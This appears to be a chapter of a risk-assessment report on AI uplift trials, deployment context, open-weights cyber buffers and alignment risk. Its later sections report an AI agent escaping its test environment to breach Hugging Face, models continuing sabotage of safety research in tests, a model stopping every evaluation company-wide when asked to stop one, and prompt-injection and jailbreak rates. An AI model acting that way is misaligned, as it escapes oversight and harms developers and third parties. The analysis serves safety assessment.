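Most public uplift trials concern biology, because governments and developers fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning chance could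 easily explain it.

In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had teams play attackers and write plans, which experts scored. Teams with one model did slightly worse than teams with only the internet, and teams with another did slightly better, but again neither difference was significant. These participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have long surpassed the ones tested.

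Anthropic's trials for its 2025 models gave larger effects. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The online primer *Claude 4* reports that in the Claude Opus 4 trial, the control group scored 25%, plus or minus 13 points, and the group with the model scored 63%, also plus or minus 13. The ratio is 2.53 and the difference is 38 points.

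Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest ratio it considered an acceptable risk, and it judged 2.53 close enough to that limit to be a concern. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, which it called "a precautionary and provisional action". Caution was sensible with so few participants. If the margins describe the uncertainty in the two averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

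A limit on the ratio also becomes impossible to exceed if the control group scores high enough. Nobody can score more than 100%, so once the control group scores above about 36%, even perfect plans can't reach a ratio of 2.8. If ordinary internet resources improved enough, a model could help everyone write a flawless plan and still pass. A limit on the score itself would not have this problem.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The tasks came from eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest. The control condition allowed internet use without AI, and the other condition added several leading AI models of 2025.

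Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large effect, although most answers remained wrong. On three of the four question sets that experts also took, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet and at most half an hour per question.

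### From the screen to the laboratory

Answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. The few trials that had tested this had at most ten participants.

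Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a far larger study. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and the basics of using AI. The 76 people in the control group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

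The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with an AI model that prevents three quarters of completions as with one that more than doubles them.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

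This trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence that they had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and far fewer did. They calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

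The two 2026 studies tested largely the same models, so the contrast between their results is informative, although the participants and tasks differed and this isn't a controlled comparison. With models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, novices answered about three and a half times as many questions correctly, but the laboratory trial found no clear increase in completed work. Hong and colleagues found some plausible reasons for the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The models also frequently recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, which a novice would be unlikely to notice.

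### Experts, and tasks that stand in for the real one

Anthropic has also run trials with more knowledgeable participants, biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. In late 2025, it asked them to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult published procedure. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as those with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from the same kind of trial for Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, the report a company issues about a model's tests. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six.

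The biologists' protocols improved a good deal, but even the best had two critical failures and would not have worked. The model therefore gave clear uplift if we measure average quality, but none if we count working protocols. Both results are correct, but the second is closer to what a safety assessor needs to know. A rise in average quality may be an earlier warning, since people who make fewer mistakes each year will at some point make none.

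The groups in these trials are so small that their rankings can be unreliable. The ten biologists who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those who later used the newer Opus 4.6. The older model may have been better at this task, but its group could also spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and one or two unusually careful people can change the average of a group of ten. In a chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with only three who didn't.

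It is also unclear whether beginners or experts gain more. Some of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview found that it helped most in areas the user knew little about, though one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Two months later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help on scientific tasks to people with more expertise. Experts also gained more on average in OpenAI's 2024 results. These findings are compatible if a model teaches a beginner many new things but only an expert can catch its mistakes.

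A small gain among experts can add more total risk than a large gain among novices. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding at some attack, and 100 experts each have a 1-in-100 chance. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 0.1 among the novices and 1 among the experts. Doubling the novices' chances adds 0.1 expected successes, while raising the experts' chances by 50% adds 0.5. If a model did both, a trial with novices alone would miss most of the added danger. Trials with experts are harder to arrange, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the organisers of the laboratory trial, recommends that researchers start piloting designs for them now.

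These tasks are all proxies, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out an attack. A proxy can understate a model's effect. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance for each step to 65%, the chance of completing all five rises to nearly 12%, almost four times as high. A small trial of one step could easily miss the increase from 50% to 65%.

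A proxy can also overstate the effect if it leaves out a step where the model doesn't help. If there is a sixth step with a 1% chance of success with or without the model, the overall chance rises only from 0.03% to 0.12%. The ratio is still almost four, but the absolute difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so their trial can't show how much, if at all, AI would help an attacker get them.

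A trial's result also depends on how well people use the model, which may change even if the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Skilled users would probably have gained more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

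### When the control group uses AI

Removing AI from the control group used to be easy, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to avoid these summaries, but couldn't rule out that some used AI elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers and network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional use. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions.

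More widespread AI use in the control group would have made the model seem less helpful than it was. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it. If four in ten members of the control group secretly use AI, the group's success rate rises to 18%. The ratio between the two groups' success rates then falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 12.

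If a trial strictly blocks AI tools, people in the control group can't use AI summaries or a free chatbot, which are now ordinary resources. The trial then measures uplift over the internet of a few years ago. Anthropic openly uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline, a choice other developers might dispute.

Tasks that people can attempt without AI also become harder to find. In June 2026 Anthropic gave teams of one biologist and one AI specialist 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All six teams had Mythos 5, so expert graders provided the comparison by estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. Their average estimate was 72.5 working days. Anthropic reports that in a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But people can misjudge how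 they would have managed without a tool, and a control group is meant to catch such mistakes.

Expert ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic asks specialists to rate a model's uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means it gave nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means it gave the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The baseline is therefore what each specialist imagines a web search would have found. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

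### How often developers measure against a baseline

Tse and colleagues, who work for Z.AI and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, published their framework for open-weights models in November 2026. They recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models, and testing less intensively when a release is well behind the best closed models. They also say that most current evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines, but they do so in a single sentence, give no count, and cite a report from January 2025. This is weak evidence about practice in late 2026, although developers would hardly need the recommendation if they already made these comparisons routinely.

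In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for human uplift trials at seven developers and listed only Anthropic's. It listed none for Zhipu AI, since renamed Z.AI, and omitted OpenAI's 2024 study.

According to GovAI's essay, the shortage of people who can run such trials and the speed of commercial releases are bigger obstacles than money. The essay proposes a separate programme of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether the quick tests developers use at each release predict what people can actually do. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic then issued system cards for new Mythos models in April, June and September, so a trial on Hong and colleagues' timetable would have reported on each model after its successor had appeared.

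## How deployment changes the risk of the same model

Researchers choose the conditions of an uplift trial. Outside the trial, the developer decides who can use the model and what it can control, and other people's defences determine how much harm its output can do. These factors are part of C, the context in the four-part claim, and can change the same model's risk a thousandfold.

### Is safety a property of the model?

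Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main reason is that the model lacks the information to tell whether a request is harmful. For example, a phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open a link. The email itself is ordinary, and only the page behind the link is malicious. The fraudster doesn't need to show the model that page, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

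Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so the only way to ensure that a model never helps is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist doesn't need a model that lies, because they can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

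The claim is narrower than the title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse and exempts content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor originally also exempted sexual images made without consent, but dropped that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Developers can still make a model refuse to generate any nude images, which inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

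Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either one are unhelpful. The two positions are compatible. Nobody can judge how safe a car is without knowing where people will drive it, but good brakes are still worth fitting. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless.

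Events since 2024 have strengthened O'Keefe's side. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, though Kapoor and colleagues had seen little added risk in this area two years earlier. Software had not worsened enough to explain the difference. Most of the change was in what models could do, and a test of the model alone could detect it.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety work, which examines a model's general abilities and the controls its developer can add, from "downstream" work, which examines a finished system in the place where people use it. They want upstream findings to prompt downstream questions. For example, researchers know that AI systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training. Someone assessing a self-driving car trained in France for use in Germany would therefore ask whether German road signs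 differ in ways that would lead it into danger.

Neither kind of assessment covers every harm equally well:

| Harm | What a test of the model can show | What depends on the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Whether the model produces them | Very little |
| Wrong medical advice | How often the model is wrong | Who relies on the advice, and whether a clinician checks it |
| Phishing | How persuasive the emails are | Email filters, login checks and the page behind the link |
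| Attacks on software | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws | Who is asking, and whether the owner has fixed the flaw |
| An agent that exceeds its instructions | How often it does so in tests | What it can reach, and who can stop it |

### Who has access

A developer can get some of the context a request lacks by finding out who is asking. A bank's security team and a thief might ask a model to find flaws in the same banking software, in the same words. A developer that looks only at the words will turn away some honest users and help some attackers, however strict it is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users instead, for example through their institution or with identity checks like those banks use. An attacker can easily invent a reason for a request, but faking an employer is harder.

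Anthropic restricted a whole model in this way in April 2026. By its account, Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company kept the model off general sale and gave access to partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

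If the same model had been on open sale, thieves would have had these abilities too. But restricted access also leaves out many defenders. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, and estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A small hospital was unlikely to be among the first 200. In October the company opened a broader programme with three tiers of access, which lets qualifying security professionals use its strongest models with fewer automatic blocks. These users have weaker safeguards than the public but may still pose less risk, because the company has checked who they are.

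### Tools, permissions and human review

Checking who uses a model does much less to reduce the risk from what the model does on its own. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk, and that assessments should cover the model together with its tools, controlling software and degree of autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in alarming its readers, but this point doesn't depend on its figures. If a model can only write text, a person has to carry out the attack, whereas an agent with a command line may be able to carry it out itself.

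A model used only as an agent inside its own developer has no public users, and so no criminals among them. But it may still write code for the company's servers, run experiments and handle valuable files. In July 2026, according to Booz Allen, an AI model discovered new software flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* refers to the incident as OpenAI's breach. An assessment limited to what the public could do with the model would have missed this danger.

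Developers can limit what an agent can damage. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete the records, as long as the restriction holds. Developers can also have people approve the agent's actions, but how much this helps depends on the reviewers' workload. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 changes to a company's software each day, and one in a thousand is dangerous. Reviewers read all of them and catch 90% of the dangerous ones, so one gets through every five days. The company then runs the agent ten times as fast, but its reviewers can still read only 2,000 changes a day. The agent now proposes 20 dangerous changes a day, and the reviewers catch about 2 of them. About 90 times as many dangerous changes reach the company's systems as before, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

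A company might hand the extra review to other AI models. McDermid and colleagues warn of common mode failures, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous action in 100, all three will miss the same action only one time in a million. If the checks all use the same underlying model, an action that gets past one may get past the others, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 100. Even models from different companies may share weaknesses if they were trained on the same data.

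### The number of uses

A failure rate also means little unless we know how often people use the model. Suppose a model fails seriously once in every million conversations. A company that uses it for 10,000 conversations a week should expect about one serious failure every two years. A service with a billion conversations a week should expect 1,000 a week.

The risk per conversation is the same in both services, so someone deciding whether to use the model would have no reason to prefer the small one, but a regulator who counts victims would. If the regulator set a limit of one serious failure a week for a whole service, the small service would easily meet it and the large one would exceed it a thousandfold. The large service also provides a hundred thousand times as much benefit, which is a reason to tolerate more failures in total.

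Testing also becomes harder as the service grows. Kalra and Paddock's method for driverless cars implies that a developer would need about 3 million test conversations without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The large service would need a rate of one in 100 billion to have only 0.01 failures a week. Confirming that rate would take about 300 billion conversations, or nearly six years of the service's traffic.

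McDermid and colleagues contrast the failure targets of traditional engineering, which may be one in a million hours or operations, with tests in which tens of percent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeed. The first figure is a rate across all use, while the second covers only attacks, so comparing them directly can make AI models look less safe than they are. They add that the acceptable level depends on the context of use. If 30% of jailbreaks succeed, but only one conversation in a million is a serious attempt, the rate of successful attacks is 0.3 per million conversations. At that rate, a company with 10,000 conversations a week would expect one successful attack in about six years, while a service with a billion conversations a week would expect 300 a week.

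### Whether the developer can take the model back

A developer that finds a problem in a model on its own servers can change the safeguards, ban users or switch the model off. Closed models are still far from secure. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, but the companies could fix the models afterwards. Hosted access can also end at short notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company had to make Mythos 5 unavailable under US export controls and later restored it for some American organisations with the government's approval.

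No government or company can withdraw a model once its weights are open, because people keep their own copies. Monitoring and user bans don't work on a copy that someone runs privately, so the remaining protection is mostly the model's training to refuse, which is weak. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that people who can't do this themselves can download an altered version. They regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the more durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, though users can still give it the missing information.

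An undetected danger in a model can do more harm if the release is irreversible. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, which would cause ten serious incidents a month. If the developer hosts the model and can fix or withdraw it within a month, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 1, or 0.5 incidents. If it publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 24, or 12 incidents. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

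Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model and run it without sending private data to another company. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. A full comparison has to include such benefits, but a developer still can't take back the weights after releasing them.

### When the surroundings change

OpenAI's GPT-2 shows how judgments of a model's safety can change after its release. In February 2019 the company announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is harmless by today's standards, because its text often becomes incoherent within a few paragraphs and propagandists can get far better models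 for free.

The full GPT-2 model that people can download today is the same one OpenAI withheld for nine months. Its marginal risk is now close to zero because the alternatives have improved. It is hard to say whether the model was ever dangerous, because the lack of misuse in 2019 might mean either that the staged release worked or that the model was never much use to criminals.

Better defences can also make a model safer, and in that case people are better protected. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can fall above or below the threshold for release depending on how resilient the society that receives it is. The invented example below uses one model that is good at attacking software. Each malicious user tries one serious attack a year, and the regulator tolerates at most two successful attacks a year in total.

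| Deployment | Malicious users | Get past the safeguards | Attacks that then succeed | Expected successes a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 vetted organisations, few safeguards | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 0.01 | Safe |
| Public service on the developer's servers | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 | Safe |
| Open weights | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 100 | Not safe |
| Open weights, after owners have fixed most flaws | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 1 | Safe |

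The 0.1 malicious users in the table means a one-in-ten chance that a single person at one of the organisations misuses the model. In the last row, the open release is safe because software owners have made the necessary repairs, which they must do before the release. If the developer publishes the weights first, attackers can use the model until the repairs are finished.

### Restricting access to buy time

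The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks developers and governments should plan around the delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues for treating the gap as temporary because matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper each year, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can track the few most advanced models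 by watching the largest computing clusters, but to keep one particular ability away from terrorists for good, it would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first check a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to check anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Real nuclear weapons have a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, yet controlling them has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out.

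Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and that researchers could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner, for example with uplift trials, so that defenders start earlier. But the buffer only helps if somebody uses it to prepare. Toner's examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, they include stockpiling protective equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

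Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to organise such work. They assume that certain people already have a model with some ability, and look for places to interrupt the path from its use to serious harm. A company can help to avoid a phishing attack by making staff contact details harder to collect. It can defend against emails that still arrive by warning staff and by letting very few people open sensitive files. If a thief gets in anyway, it can limit the damage, perhaps by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. Societies have adapted to other technologies in this way. In Britain, speed limits and safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths while cars remained in use.

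It is hard to know how prepared a society is. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring this by defining the shock that a society should withstand, identifying the capacities that would help, and then choosing indicators for them. Until somebody does this well, a developer that says the world is ready for its model is largely guessing.

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. The buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive together, or the operators of critical systems may be very slow to change. Toner also limits the argument to misuse. Delaying a model's public release doesn't protect a developer from its own agent, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

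### How long the buffer lasts

Cybersecurity is the best test so far, because several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and longer simulated attacks on computer networks. The best open model trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and found it 4 months behind in cyber ability and 6 months behind overall.

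Two later estimates cover newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks.

| Assessor | Open model | Matches closed models from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
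| AISI, long attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new long attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | June 2026 | About 5 months |

These figures suggest a buffer of roughly four to seven months, with no clear sign that it is still shrinking. In the July comparison, AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so matching scores there don't guarantee equal success against a well-guarded company.

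For Mythos Preview, the length of the buffer depends on what counts as catching up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. By that standard, the buffer lasted less than five months. On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of about January or February, which would mean that it had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, but an attacker doesn't need a model that equals Mythos Preview on every test.

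Defenders used the time to find flaws much faster than they could fix them. Project Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and fixing them. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws a week for ten weeks, and software makers fix 400 a week. When the open model arrives after 21 weeks, or about five months, the makers have fixed 8,400 flaws and 1,600 known flaws remain. If defenders had found twice as many, 11,600 would remain. If the makers had instead fixed 500 a week, they would have fixed all of the original 10,000.

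Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the restriction mattered so much. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, then emerged. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is more nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software.

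GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about the danger in April, though. By the time its weights came out, defenders had spent more than four months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview. The month could have been quiet because they had used that buffer to fix enough of the worst flaws, or because the danger had been small all along. Lambert's stronger argument is that a working browser attack is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

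Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes corrected code for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 worth of computing, the model produced a web page that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded it.

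For the Firefox fixes examined in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median time from fix to release was 19 days. That is fast for the industry, and Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which is less than the 19-day median. Firefox also downloads its updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them, whereas flaws in the software that large organisations run typically take many weeks or months to repair. Those repairs could use up most of a five-month buffer even if defenders found every flaw on the first day.

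## Why a better-behaved model can carry more risk

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was mainly worried about what people would do with the model. It also assessed the alignment-related risk, which is the risk that the model would do harm nobody had asked for while it worked inside the company. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released, "by a significant margin", yet also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

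Anthropic explains this with an analogy to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain. The danger of the route can outweigh the extra care. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

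Most of the harm considered in this assessment is indirect. Anthropic looked at six ways the model could make a later disaster more likely, such as undermining safety research or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

### How Mythos Preview behaved

Mythos Preview behaved much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on most tests. Misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. In a simulation that tempted models to damage a live computer system to finish a task, Mythos Preview took destructive action 0.3% of the time, which Anthropic calls a significant improvement on all its earlier models.

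The table gives further results. Its first three rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card also lists results for older models.

| What the model did | Mythos Preview | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 95% | Sonnet 4.6: 77% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 94% | Sonnet 4.6: 85% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages | 6% | Sonnet 4.6: 51% |
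| Continued sabotage that testers had begun | 7% | Opus 4.6: 3%; Sonnet 4.6: 4% |
| Reproduced known software flaws | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67%; Sonnet 4.6: 65% |

Mythos Preview was more likely than the earlier models to continue sabotage that had already begun. Outside testers gave each model a transcript in which an AI had started to compromise safety research, and measured how often the model carried on. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. Such a transcript would rarely come up in ordinary use, and the testers never saw Mythos Preview start compromising research on its own.

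Anthropic's staff also used the model for their own work and saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model stopped every similar evaluation running across the company. Anthropic attributes the rise in incidents partly to wider use of the model and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in the early versions.

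### Four numbers that multiply

Anthropic divides the risk into two parts: the chance that the model attempts something harmful, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Two more numbers complete the calculation, how many actions the model takes and how much damage a successful attempt does:

expected harm = actions × rate of harmful attempts × chance an attempt succeeds × damage

Harmful attempts here include reckless shortcuts as well as deliberate attacks, because Anthropic's assessment covers both. The figures below are invented, and the damage is in arbitrary units.

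| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | × 10 |
| Rate of harmful attempts | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | ÷ 10 |
| Chance an attempt succeeds | 0.1 | 0.5 | × 5 |
| Damage per success | 1 | 10 | × 10 |
| Expected harm a year | 10 | 500 | × 50 |

The old model takes 1,000,000 actions a year, and one in 10,000 is a harmful attempt, which makes 100 attempts. One in ten succeeds and does 1 unit of damage, so the expected harm is 10 units a year. The new model misbehaves a tenth as often per action but takes ten times as many actions, so it also makes 100 harmful attempts. Half of them succeed and each success does 10 units of damage, so the expected harm is 500 units a year.

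The other three changes together multiply the harm by 10 × 5 × 10, or 500. For the new model to do no more harm than the old one, its attempt rate would have to be 500 times lower, or one attempt in 5 million actions. If the rate were only ten times lower, the new model would still do 50 times as much harm as the old one.

Anthropic gives reasons to expect all three increases. People use a more capable model for more work, give it more powerful access and watch it less closely. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user would not expect, so the user is less likely to notice when something is wrong. It can also do more damage when it goes wrong, especially if it is good at attacking software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a shorter explanation, that more capable models can do more harm if they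 fail. This is true, but in the example greater damage accounts for only a factor of ten. The rest comes from how people use the model and how often its attempts succeed.

Ability can matter a great deal even when two models behave about the same. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, a later but less capable model, had a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview. In a test on an old version of Firefox with some defences removed, Mythos Preview built a complete working attack in 71% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 9%. If the two models attempted such an attack equally often without permission, Mythos Preview would succeed about eight times as often.

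The formula uses averages, which can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose 1% of the new model's actions involve critical systems, where a successful attempt does 1,000 units of damage, and attempts elsewhere do none. Averaged over all its actions, the damage from a successful attempt is still 10 units. If the 100 attempts are spread at random, the expected harm is still 500. If the model makes all of them while working on critical systems, the expected harm is 100 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50,000.

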